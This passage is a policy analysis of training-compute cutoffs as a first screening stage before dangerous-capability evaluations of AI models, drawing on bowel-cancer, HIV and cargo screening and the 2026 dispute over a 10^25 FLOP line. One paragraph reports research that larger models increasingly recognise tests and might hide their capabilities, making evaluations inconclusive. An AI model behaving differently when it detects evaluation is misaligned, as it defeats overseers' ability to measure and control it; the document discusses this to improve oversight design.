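When the assumption fails, the tests are conditionally dependent. With positive dependence, the second test is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. With negative dependence, the pattern is reversed. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two Covid tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and the virus may be gone by then, so an infected person who is positive on one test may well be negative on the other.

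Fanshawe and colleagues measured positive dependence in a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Of ten people with cancer, nine tested positive the first time, and eight of those nine tested positive again. The one person whose cancer the first test missed also tested negative the second time. Assuming independence, the researchers calculated that two tests would find 99% of cancers, but the two tests together found 90%, the same as the first test alone. People without cancer also tended to get the same result twice. About 9% of them tested positive the second time, but among those who had tested positive the first time, 63 of 129, or nearly half, did so again.

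In the cancer tests that Geng and colleagues studied, as in the invented AI example, the first test finds about half of the cases. In their comparison of 617 cancer patients with 580 people without cancer, the first test had a sensitivity of 49.9% and the second 60.0%. If the tests were independent, the two in series would find 0.499 × 0.600, or about 30%, of the cancers. They found 39.9%. The formula therefore needs the second test's sensitivity among the cancer patients the first test flagged, which is 39.9 divided by 49.9, or 80%. Among the patients whose cancer the first test missed, the second found only about 40%. Some of this dependence arises because the second test uses the first test's protein measurements in its score.

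The same thing could happen with AI models, in either direction. Suppose evaluators test all 20 dangerous models in the example, 10 on each side of the cutoff, and catch 16. They report a sensitivity of 80%, which is consistent with every row below.

| How the evaluation performs | Caught above the cutoff | Caught below the cutoff | Reported sensitivity | Net sensitivity of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
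| Equally well on both groups | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Better on large models | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 50% |
| Worse on large models | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% | 30% |

In regular use, the evaluators see only the models above the cutoff, so the screen catches 8, 10 or 6 of the 20. No row of the table exceeds the detection ceiling. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, accounts for dependence between the tests by adding a covariance term. Net sensitivity is then Se1 × Se2 + covariance, where Se2 is the general figure. The covariance in the table is 0, +0.10 and −0.10.

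The error could be even larger because large models are expensive, so a test collection may contain few of them. If 80 of 100 dangerous test models were small, an evaluation could catch those 80, miss the 20 large ones and have a reported sensitivity of 80%. The same evaluation would catch no dangerous models if it were used after a compute cutoff that selected only the large ones.

Gardner and Greiner (2000), reviewing how researchers validate tests for animal diseases, show that estimates of sensitivity and specificity can vary among populations and subpopulations. Penn State teaches that both are characteristics of the test and that the population does not affect them. This simplification is risky for a compute screen because the cutoff deliberately selects an unusual subpopulation.

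It is unclear which way the dependence runs for AI models. Large models may be harder to evaluate because they may be better at recognising a test, and a model that recognises one might hide what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal ability to tell tests from ordinary use rose with size, following a regular curve across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models, with more sizes from each family, and found no single curve that fit them all. Within a family, this ability sometimes rose and fell as models got larger, and sometimes declined. Test recognition was also consistently stronger inside the models than in their behaviour, so a model that can tell it is in a test won't necessarily act on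 it.

In at least one case, reported in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's frequent statements that it was in a test made the results unreliable. The formulas can't account for an inconclusive evaluation until the regulator decides how to treat it. If the developer may release the model anyway, every dangerous model with an inconclusive evaluation lowers Se2.

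Se2 could instead be higher among flagged models than in a general collection. In some of the statistical models that Fanshawe and colleagues review, the results of two tests are dependent because both are affected by a hidden "intensity" of disease, so a severe case is likely to show up on both. Similarly, if large dangerous AI models tend to be far above a capability threshold, and small ones only just above it, evaluators will catch the large ones more easily.

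The results of the two stages can also be dependent among harmless models. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) note in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that positive dependence between two tests' specificities lowers the specificity of using them in series. The harmless models above a compute cutoff are likely to be among the most capable harmless models, and so the easiest to mistake for dangerous ones. If the evaluation cleared only 80% of them instead of 95%, it would wrongly hold back about 4 of the 19, and the positive predictive value after both stages would fall from 89% to 68%.

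A regulator can avoid most of this by measuring Se2 and Sp2 on models above its own cutoff, but very few of those models may be dangerous. Fanshawe and colleagues had only ten cancers from which to estimate the sensitivity of a single stool test. Their estimate was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to almost 100%. With 10 dangerous models above the cutoff, an estimate of Se2 would be similarly imprecise, even if evaluators knew for certain which models were dangerous.

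## Checking the plan against medical and security screening

Bowel cancer screening programmes can estimate their error rates from thousands of confirmed cancers, and some have recorded what happened when they changed their cutoff. Their first test is the faecal immunochemical test (FIT). People collect a stool sample at home, and a laboratory measures the sample's haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red. If the level is above a cutoff, given in micrograms per gram of stool (µg/g), the programme offers a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and can remove growths before they turn into cancer.

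FIT resembles a compute cutoff in that its result is a number, so a screening programme can set the cutoff at any level. The number is also only an indirect sign of cancer. Some tumours don't bleed, and most people with blood in their stool don't have cancer.

### What a lower cutoff finds and what it costs

Selby, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Sex, Age, and Positivity Threshold on Fecal Immunochemical Test Accuracy*, pooled 46 studies with 2.4 million participants. To compare cutoffs, they used only the studies in which everyone had a colonoscopy. Out of 100,000 people, about 6,200 would test positive at a cutoff between 10 and 20 µg/g, and about 9,300 at a cutoff of 10 or less. The lower cutoff would detect 312 cancers instead of 269, with about 70 more referrals for each additional cancer.

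England has used a much higher cutoff of 120 µg/g. In *Impact of changes to the interscreening interval and faecal immunochemical test threshold*, Li, Seedher and colleagues (2022) analysed a pilot study of 27,238 people. The pilot offered further examination to everyone with at least 20 µg/g, so the researchers could see which cancers a higher cutoff would have missed. A cutoff of 120 would have referred 2.1% of participants and found 43 cancers, while a cutoff of 20 would have referred 7.8% and found 74. They estimated that a cutoff of 120 had a sensitivity of 47.8%, which implies about 90 cancers in the whole group. The approximate figures in the table are based on that total.

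| Study and cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selby and colleagues, 10 µg/g or less | 80% | 91% | 9.3% |
| Selby and colleagues, over 10 and up to 20 µg/g | 69% | 94% | 6.2% |
| English pilot, 20 µg/g | about 82% | about 92% | 7.8% |
| English pilot, 120 µg/g | 48% | about 98% | 2.1% |

At 120 µg/g, FIT misses about half of the cancers, as the compute cutoff did in the invented example with 400 models. In England in 2023, only 76% of people with a positive result went on to the second stage, a follow-up examination (Whyte and Sun, 2025, *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*). If people with cancer attended at the same rate and the doctors missed nothing, one round of screening would find 0.478 × 0.76, or about 36%, of the cancers among people who returned a kit.

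### Why programmes choose different cutoffs

Programmes usually accept a first test this insensitive because they can't provide enough colonoscopies. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that cutoffs in Europe range from 15 µg/g in the Czech Republic to 120 in England, with Denmark at 20 and France at 30. The UK National Screening Committee regards 20 as optimal but recommends moving towards it gradually because of the extra work for colonoscopy and pathology services, according to Cancer Research UK.

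Whyte and Sun calculated that a cutoff of 20 would increase the workload in England from about 103,000 positive tests a year to 394,000, and the number of cancers found from about 6,300 to 12,100. The number of people whose bowel is perforated during the second-stage examination would rise from 86 to 329.

For now, England is lowering its cutoff only to 80 µg/g, and is phasing in the change until March 2028 so that screening centres can recruit staff. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), the change is expected to produce 36% more positive results and find 663 more cancers each year.

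The Netherlands, by contrast, raised its cutoff. Its programme began in 2014 with a cutoff of 15 µg/g, which pilot studies had suggested was manageable. More people took part than expected, more of them tested positive, and referrals soon exceeded the number of colonoscopies hospitals could do. Halfway through the year, the programme changed the cutoff to 47 µg/g. Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, compared people screened before and after the change. The share testing positive fell from 10.1% to 6.3%, and cancers found fell from 6.0 to 4.8 per 1,000 participants.

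A regulator with few evaluators would be in the same position and might set a high compute cutoff for the same reason. It should then say that the cutoff mainly reflects how many models its evaluators can handle. Otherwise developers and the public may take the number for an estimate of where the danger begins.

### HIV: a first test that misses almost nothing

HIV testing has a much more sensitive first stage. The World Health Organization recommends three tests in series, the first with a sensitivity of at least 99% and the other two with a specificity of at least 98%, according to *Detection of New HIV Cases Under Epidemic Control*, a case study of Botswana. One widely used first test detects both antibodies and a viral protein. *Screening and diagnostic testing protocols for HIV and Syphilis infections* cites the manufacturer's figures for this test, 100% sensitivity for antibodies and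 99.8% specificity.

About 0.7% of adults aged 15 to 49 worldwide were living with HIV in 2024, according to *The Diagnostic Value of Signal-to-Cutoff Ratios*. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 such adults with a first test that has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.8%. The test flags 693 of the 700 infected people and 199 of the 99,300 others, so 78% of the positive results are correct. If the tests err independently, a second test with a specificity of 98% would reduce the 199 false positives to about 4, and a third test would usually remove those.

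Since 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended a similar sequence for HIV testing, which ends if the first result is negative. *Spectrum of false positivity* describes a case in which following the sequence would have produced two incorrect diagnoses.

HIV tests can be both sensitive and specific because they detect the virus or the body's response to it. Training compute is a much less direct sign of danger. Dangerous and harmless models overlap in how much compute they took to train, just as people with and without bowel cancer overlap in how much blood a laboratory finds in their stool. A regulator can copy the order of the HIV tests, but to catch anywhere near 99% of dangerous models using compute alone, it would have to set a much lower cutoff and accept many more false positives.

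### Cargo containers: what the auditors found

About 13.4 million cargo containers arrived at American seaports in the 2011 fiscal year, far more than U.S. Customs and Border Protection could inspect. The agency's computers score every shipment's risk by adding up points for warning signs, such as a possible match with a known terrorist or a missing address. Officers must hold high-risk shipments and either scan them, by X-ray or a similar method, or search them by hand, unless further research removes the concern. That year the agency scanned 4.13% of containers.

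*Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, reports that the system had rated only 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat between summer 2011 and spring 2012 as high risk, and the rest as medium or low. It had also rated 3.6% of examined shipments without a threat as high risk. A high-risk rating therefore multiplied the odds of a threat by only 6.3/3.6, or 1.75. By the same calculation, a positive FIT at England's cutoff multiplies the odds of cancer by about 24.

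These figures count shipments that resembled a terrorist weapon in certain respects, because nobody had found an actual terrorist weapon in a container. They do not mean that 94% of smuggled weapons enter the United States. Officers also used the score only as a starting point. They did their own research and could examine a low-risk shipment if it looked suspicious. Some ports picked containers regardless of risk, such as every seventh one off a ship, and a separate programme selected shipments at random. The agency knows about the 93.7% only because officers examined those shipments anyway. If they had opened only the high-risk ones, the system would have appeared to miss nothing.

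The auditors also criticized how the agency managed the system. Before introducing new scoring rules in early 2011, the agency had estimated how they would affect officers' workload, but not whether they would find more threats than the old ones. It then took 18 months to measure their performance, and had never decided what level would be too low. The earlier rules had identified about 20% of threats, but the agency had since changed how it measured performance, so nobody could tell whether the new rules were worse.

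The second stage's records also had gaps. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2010) reviewed 391 high-risk shipments and found that 57 lacked enough documentation to support the decision to inspect them or let them through. An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake by recording that it cleared a flagged model but not why.

In 2007, Congress tried to end selection by requiring every container to be scanned at its foreign port by July 2012. The government extended the deadline by two years, and GAO reported that it was still unclear whether scanning every container was feasible.

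### How AI models differ from patients and containers

Bowel screening can tolerate an insensitive first test partly because it repeats the test every two years, and a tumour that bleeds too little to be detected in one round may bleed more by the next. After the Dutch programme raised its cutoff, the first round found 1.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 people. The second round found 2.1 per 1,000 in this group, compared with 1.4 among people first screened at the lower cutoff. This made up more than half of the difference. The difference that remained after two rounds was not statistically significant for cancer alone, but it was for cancers and advanced growths combined.

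A finished model's training compute does not change, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP will fall below a 10^26 cutoff however many times the compute is counted. The regulator would flag the model only if the regulator lowered the cutoff, or if someone trained the model further and the extra compute counted. The developer's next model may well exceed the cutoff, but evaluating that model would not assess the earlier one, which people may still be using. A compute cutoff should therefore be compared with the sensitivity of a single screening round, which was below 50% in England.

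Missed cancers also surface without further screening, because patients develop symptoms. In *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* (2022), Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues matched 2.3 million Dutch test results with the national cancer registry. The first round of screening had found 12,183 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 2,256 in people who had tested negative, before their next invitation was due. The cancers diagnosed after a negative test tended to be more advanced. Among colon cancers, 28% had reached the most advanced stage, compared with 7% of those found by screening.

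AI models have no such registry. A model with a dangerous capability might never show it, or might show it only when somebody uses the model to do harm, and investigators might not trace the harm back to the model. A low number of reported incidents is therefore much weaker evidence that a screen works than a low number of cancers found between screening rounds.

Medical screening also has far more cases to study than AI screening does. With 2.3 million participants, Breekveldt and colleagues could estimate first-round sensitivity as 84.4%, with a 95% confidence interval just over one percentage point wide, though a second method, which compares the missed cancers with the number expected without screening, gave 76.4%. *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection*, a review, pooled only four studies of FIT at 20 µg/g or more, and its sensitivity estimate of 87% had an interval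 from 56% to 97%. AI models above 10^25 FLOP numbered only in the dozens in mid-2025, too few for a large trial, and nobody knows how many models below that line are dangerous.

The error rates would soon change. As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below a fixed compute cutoff, so a 2024 estimate of its sensitivity will be too optimistic in 2026. HIV tests also perform differently in different groups. *Serological diagnosis and prevalence of HIV-1 infection in Russian metropolitan areas* reports that one test had a specificity of 99.89% in the general population and 96.37% among drug users in a high-risk cohort. But the biology changes little from year to year, so a hospital can rely on a five-year-old study.

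Developers also know the cutoff and choose how much compute to use. Patients can't easily control how much blood is in their stool, and they have little reason to cheat on a test that might save their lives. Smugglers have a strong incentive to evade screening, so the customs agency keeps its scoring rules confidential, and GAO left sensitive details out of its public report. A compute cutoff has to be public because developers must know whether to notify the regulator, so any developer can plan a run to finish just below it, at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

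A developer may stay below the cutoff without meaning to evade evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with an ordinary wish to save money. A developer also gives up more by evading than a smuggler does, because the developer has to accept a weaker model while the smuggler only has to fill in a false address. The temptation is greatest just above the cutoff, where using slightly less compute avoids the whole evaluation. The cargo audit is therefore a better guide than the cancer programmes to how developers may respond.

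The last difference is who suffers from a mistake. In bowel screening, the same person risks both an unnecessary colonoscopy and a missed cancer, and can decline the test. In HIV screening, others share the risk, since an undiagnosed person may infect them. With AI models, the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation, while strangers bear most of the harm if screening misses a dangerous model. A developer would therefore choose a higher cutoff than the public would. For this reason, a compute screen can't depend on volunteers, and its second stage should not lose a quarter of the flagged cases, as England's bowel screening does.

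### What a regulator can copy

The case for putting a sensitive test first still holds despite these differences, and it is stronger because there is no second round. Medical programmes that don't yet have the capacity for the cutoff they want sensibly start with a higher one, publish a lower target and hire staff until they can reach it. An AI regulator could do the same by hiring evaluators. When choosing the cutoff, the regulator also has to consider how serious each kind of mistake would be, as well as its capacity.

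Putting the easier test first also makes sense for AI models. Training compute is so easy to report that a regulator could collect the figure from far more developers than it intends to evaluate. A regulator that knows the compute of models well below the cutoff can predict how many more it would flag if it lowered the cutoff. Whyte and Sun made their predictions this way, using laboratory readings that England had recorded both below and above its cutoff.

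Finally, a regulator needs a plan for the dangerous models its first test misses. In the Dutch data, 1.08% of people whose first test was just below the cutoff, between 40 and 47 µg/g, had a cancer diagnosis within two years, compared with 0.06% of those with no measurable blood. But the second group was so much larger that it accounted for 1,143 of the 2,256 missed cancers, while the first accounted for only 121. If dangerous models follow the same pattern, a regulator that checks only models just below the compute cutoff will examine the ones most likely to be dangerous but miss most of the dangerous models below it.

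## Setting a cutoff that only leads to evaluation

A regulator can flag more of the dangerous models by lowering its compute cutoff, but it will also flag more of the harmless ones. How low the cutoff can reasonably be depends on how much a flag burdens the developers of harmless models. Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that stricter requirements should have a higher cutoff, other things being equal. A screening cutoff, which leads only to an evaluation, could then be lower than an obligation cutoff.

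The best-known instruments did the opposite: the EU's AI Act imposes much heavier duties at 10^25 FLOP than Executive Order 14110 did at 10^26.

Heim and Koessler also compared possible cutoffs by their distance from the frontier, which they put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A cutoff above the frontier covers the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss risky ones. A cutoff at the frontier lets governments check companies' claims that their current models are harmless. A cutoff below the frontier, which they called a very cautious choice, leaves a wide margin of safety but flags the most models that later turn out to be harmless. Training runs have grown since then, so 10^25 FLOP is now the cautious choice.

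### The 400 models with a lower cutoff

In the earlier example, 20 of 400 models are dangerous, and a high cutoff flags 10 of them along with 19 harmless models. Suppose the regulator lowers the cutoff so that it flags 75% of the dangerous models (Se1 = 0.75) and leaves 80% of the harmless ones unflagged (Sp1 = 0.80). The evaluation still has Se2 = 0.80 and Sp2 = 0.95.

| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
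|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 10 | 15 |
| Harmless models flagged | 19 | 76 |
| Evaluations | 29 | 91 |
| Dangerous models caught | 8 | 12 |
| Dangerous models released | 12 | 8 |
| Harmless models wrongly held back | about 1 | about 4 |

The lower cutoff catches four more dangerous models but requires 62 more evaluations, or about 16 for each additional model caught. The first 29 evaluations were far more productive, with fewer than four needed for each dangerous model caught. Evaluating the other 309 models would catch another four, at about 77 evaluations each.

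If the lower cutoff triggered the full duties without an evaluation, they would apply to all 76 harmless models above it instead of about 4. They would also apply to all 15 dangerous models above it. Adding the evaluation spares about 72 harmless models from the duties but mistakenly clears 3 dangerous ones.

A regulator is more likely to choose between an obligation cutoff at the higher level and a screening cutoff at the lower one. The obligation cutoff covers 10 dangerous models and burdens 19 harmless ones. The screening cutoff catches 12 dangerous models and burdens about 4 harmless ones, but it needs 91 evaluations. Whether it is the better choice overall depends on the price of an evaluation.

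### How cheap an evaluation has to be

Heim and Koessler give their rule only in words. The condition derived here applies ordinary expected-loss reasoning to that rule and is not from their paper.

Let B be the burden that full obligations place on a harmless model, and let e be the burden of evaluating one, including the time of the evaluators and the developer's staff, any delay to the release and any temporary precautions. The derivation counts burdens on harmless models only. Let L be the expected harm from a dangerous model that is not subject to the obligations, and assume that the obligations would prevent this harm. Let p be the probability that a model with a given amount of training compute is dangerous, and assume that p rises with compute.

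With an obligation cutoff, flagging a model costs (1 − p) × B on average and prevents harm of p × L. Flagging it reduces the expected loss when

p × L > (1 − p) × B,

or in other words when the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), are above B / L. Because the odds rise with compute, the best obligation cutoff is the amount of compute at which they equal B / L.

With a screening cutoff, every flagged harmless model costs e, and a share 1 − Sp2 of them also bear the burden B by mistake. The evaluation catches only a share Se2 of the dangerous models. Flagging a model is worthwhile when

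p × Se2 × L > (1 − p) × (e + (1 − Sp2) × B),

which means that the odds have to be above (e + (1 − Sp2) × B) / (Se2 × L).

The screening cutoff is lower than the obligation cutoff when these odds are smaller than B / L. Multiplying both sides by Se2 × L removes L and leaves

e < B × (Se2 + Sp2 − 1).

Statisticians call the expression in brackets Youden's index, or J. It is 0 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. The screening cutoff is therefore lower exactly when e < B × J. In the example, J is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75, so the screening cutoff is lower only if an evaluation costs less than three-quarters as much as full obligations.

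The same result follows without algebra. For models right at the obligation cutoff, the harm that the obligations prevent equals the burden they impose. If the regulator evaluates these models first, it still prevents 80% of that harm but imposes only 5% of the burden. The difference, 75% of the burden, is the most it should spend on evaluation. If evaluation costs less than that, it has a net benefit, and the regulator can extend it to models that are somewhat less likely to be dangerous.

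The condition for setting a screening cutoff below an obligation cutoff does not include the harm from a missed model. Two regulators who value that harm at $10 million and $10 billion would choose very different cutoffs, but they should still agree on whether the screening cutoff belongs below the obligation cutoff.

### The same example in dollars

Suppose full obligations cost the developer of a harmless model $10 million and an evaluation costs $1 million. One in twenty dangerous models not subject to the obligations causes a $1 billion disaster, so L is $50 million. All figures in this example are invented. The two cutoffs divide the 400 models into three groups, and the table gives the net benefit of each policy in each group.

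| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Full obligations for all | Evaluation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher cutoff | 10 | 19 | +$310 million | +$372 million |
| Between the cutoffs | 5 | 57 | −$320 million | +$115 million |
| Below the lower cutoff | 5 | 304 | −$2,790 million | −$256 million |

In the middle group, full obligations would prevent $250 million of expected harm and cost developers of harmless models $570 million. Evaluating the models first would prevent $200 million of expected harm and cost $57 million for the evaluations, plus about $29 million for the two or three harmless models that would fail by mistake. A regulator choosing between the two cutoffs should therefore use the higher one for obligations and the lower one for screening.

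With these figures, obligations are worth imposing once the odds of danger reach 1 to 5, and evaluation is worth doing at about 1 to 27. Converting that gap into FLOP requires knowing how quickly the odds fall as compute falls, which nobody has measured. If the odds fell in proportion to compute, an obligation cutoff of 10^26 would correspond to a screening cutoff of about 1.9 × 10^25. If they fell in proportion to the square root of compute, the screening cutoff would be about 3.5 × 10^24. The argument supports a lower cutoff for screening than for obligations, but it does not establish 10^25 as the right number.

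With Se2 at 0.80 and Sp2 at 0.95, even a free evaluation is worth using only where the odds that a model is dangerous are at least one-sixteenth of those that would justify obligations without an evaluation. Below that point, the burden on harmless models that fail by mistake outweighs the benefit of catching dangerous ones.

### How well the condition holds up

Dangerous models also take time to evaluate, and their developers have to pay for safeguards. Counting those costs tightens the condition to e < (1 − p) × B × J, where p is the share of dangerous models at the obligation cutoff. In the dollar example, p would be one in five, and the maximum cost of an evaluation would fall from $7.5 million to $6 million. A $1 million evaluation is still well within that limit.

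A poor evaluation weakens the argument more. Suppose the tests were designed for the largest models and catch only 30% of the dangerous models in the middle group. The expected harm prevented in that group drops to $75 million, less than the $86 million cost of screening. Lowering the cutoff would then be a mistake, even though each evaluation is still cheap. Before lowering a cutoff, a regulator should therefore measure Se2 and Sp2 on the models it is about to add.

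When models are very likely to be dangerous, evaluating them before imposing obligations can be a disadvantage, because the evaluation will clear some dangerous ones. With the dollar figures, once the probability of danger passes about 46%, a regulator does better to impose obligations without waiting for an evaluation. A system could therefore have a low cutoff that triggers evaluation and a much higher one that triggers obligations directly. Heim and Koessler allow for something similar. They are less worried about basing firm duties on compute when the cutoff is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies, and they mention an earlier proposal to make the largest providers of computing power verify their customers' identities.

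A screening cutoff also reduces the incentive to stay just below the line, but only slightly for developers of dangerous models, which are the models the regulator most wants to see. Under an obligation cutoff, any developer saves $10 million by staying below the line. Under a screening cutoff, the developer of a harmless model saves only $1.5 million on average, which covers the evaluation and a 5% chance of obligations. The developer of a dangerous model still saves $9 million on average, because its model would probably fail the evaluation.

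### How many models would need evaluation

The workload depends on how many models lie between the two cutoffs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). At either end of these ranges, the lower cutoff would cover a little more than twice as many models as the higher one, a smaller increase than in the invented example, where evaluations more than tripled.

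In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, very expensive or otherwise important) would exceed 10^26. Its median forecast grows as follows.

| By the start of | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 | about 20 |
| 2028 | 80 | about 50 |
| 2030 | 235 | about 155 in two years |

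The forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive scenarios have about 10 and 80 models in 2027, and 61 and 528 in 2030. The median forecast would put the number of models at the end of 2028 near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

Evaluators need to know how many new models arrive each year. If the number of models above 10^25 grows from the 33 that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025 to Kumar and Manning's range, a 10^25 cutoff would flag an average of 20 to 78 new models a year, fewer at first and more later. A well-funded agency could probably manage 20. With 78, it would have to start a new evaluation about every three working days.

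The true number could be higher, especially at 10^25. Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that wanted to examine every substantially improved version would have more work. Smaller models are also less likely to count as notable, and Epoch AI warns that two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the total number of models could be at least four times its projection. A cutoff of 10^25 is now nearly that far below the frontier.

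The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may be too high, however. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If other companies are doing the same, a 10^26 cutoff will flag fewer models than expected, and more of the capable ones will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where only the lower cutoff would flag them. Evaluating the models in that range would then uncover a larger number of dangerous ones than their training compute alone would suggest.

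The cost of each evaluation also depends on how many models need one. When evaluators are fully occupied, each additional model delays others, and e should include the cost of that delay. The condition might therefore hold for the first 30 evaluations in a year but fail for the next 30, which is another reason to lower a cutoff in steps.

### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

The choice between the two numbers became a political argument in 2026. In June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposes obligations for companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published in July 2025, had suggested a lower revenue test, for example annual revenue on the order of $100 million, and called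 for exemptions to protect startups.

Politico published the draft bill that grew out of the framework in October. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected immediately, and returned to the subject on November 30 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so rules meant for advanced systems would also apply to developers of much weaker ones. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, which might give them an advantage.

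The factor of 100 is probably too large for many leading models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's models are within a factor of ten of the cutoff. Distance from the frontier is also a better argument against a cutoff that triggers obligations than against one that only triggers evaluation. The case for a screening cutoff depends on whether models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are dangerous often enough to justify evaluating them, which Sacks's comparison with the frontier does not settle.

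His point about smaller firms is stronger, because an evaluation costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one. Based on Heim and Koessler's estimates, a $1 million evaluation would add 14% to the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run and 1.4% to that of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Anthropic's answer is the size test. A startup that trains a model on 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under the framework unless it also has $500 million in AI revenue or spends $1 billion on research. Sacks has a point, though, that the draft would cover more companies over time. Heim and Koessler had already warned that cheaper computing would bring developers with fewer resources above any fixed cutoff. More companies will also pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows. But a company with that much AI revenue is not small and can afford a $1 million evaluation.

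The size test lets some dangerous models go unevaluated, because a model now has to exceed the compute cutoff and come from a large developer before anyone evaluates it. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous models above the lower cutoff in the example come from developers too small to meet the size test. The number flagged then falls from 15 to 12 and the number caught falls from 12 to between 9 and 10, which loses more than half of what the regulator gained by lowering the cutoff. If the government paid for small developers' evaluations instead, it would answer most of Sacks's objection and those models would still be evaluated.

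### What Anthropic's line triggers

As worded, the framework makes the 10^25 line part of an obligation cutoff, because "the proposed obligations" apply to every developer that meets both tests, even if no evaluation has found a problem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists transparency, independent evaluation, and government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments among the measures. Penalties would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

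The October draft has the same structure. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. Its periodic outside evaluations would take place whether or not there was any sign of danger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

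The draft works as a screen only for blocking a model, because only that power depends on evidence about the model. Developers have their other duties from the start. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment.

Safety advocates attacked the draft from the opposite side to Sacks, objecting to the quality of the second stage. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence. Bot Mutiny adds that companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. This competition would reduce e, which makes a lower cutoff look more attractive,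 but it would also reduce J. If evaluators caught only 30% of dangerous models, J would fall to 0.25, and an evaluation would have to cost less than a quarter as much as full obligations.

The court adds a third test. Hashim notes that judges would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. In the example, evaluators using the lower cutoff catch 12 of 20 dangerous models. If the department asked the court to block all 12 and the court agreed in three-quarters of the cases, the government would block 9. Mowshowitz argues that the government should instead be able to stop a model first, and that the developer should then be able to challenge the decision quickly in court. That would prevent more harm from dangerous models but place a heavier burden on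 developers whose harmless models fail evaluation by mistake.

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the existing compute definitions. The Biden administration chose 10^26 when no model on the market had reached it, and three states later used the same figure. The critics are right about this, and the same criticism applies to 10^25. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Evaluators would still need a way to choose which models to test.

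### When the evaluation is the main obligation

The case for a lower cutoff depends on evaluation being much cheaper than the obligations it might lead to, and that difference can easily disappear. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends a two-stage screen as a light-touch approach, but also warns that dangerous-capability evaluations are so expensive and slow that requiring them for every new model would kill many startups. If evaluation is that costly, the cutoff should be high, and the article therefore suggests a level between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount its author expected for GPT-5.

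Some proposals for outside scrutiny go beyond testing a single model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit's scope, auditors would need access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. They would also monitor systems continuously, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

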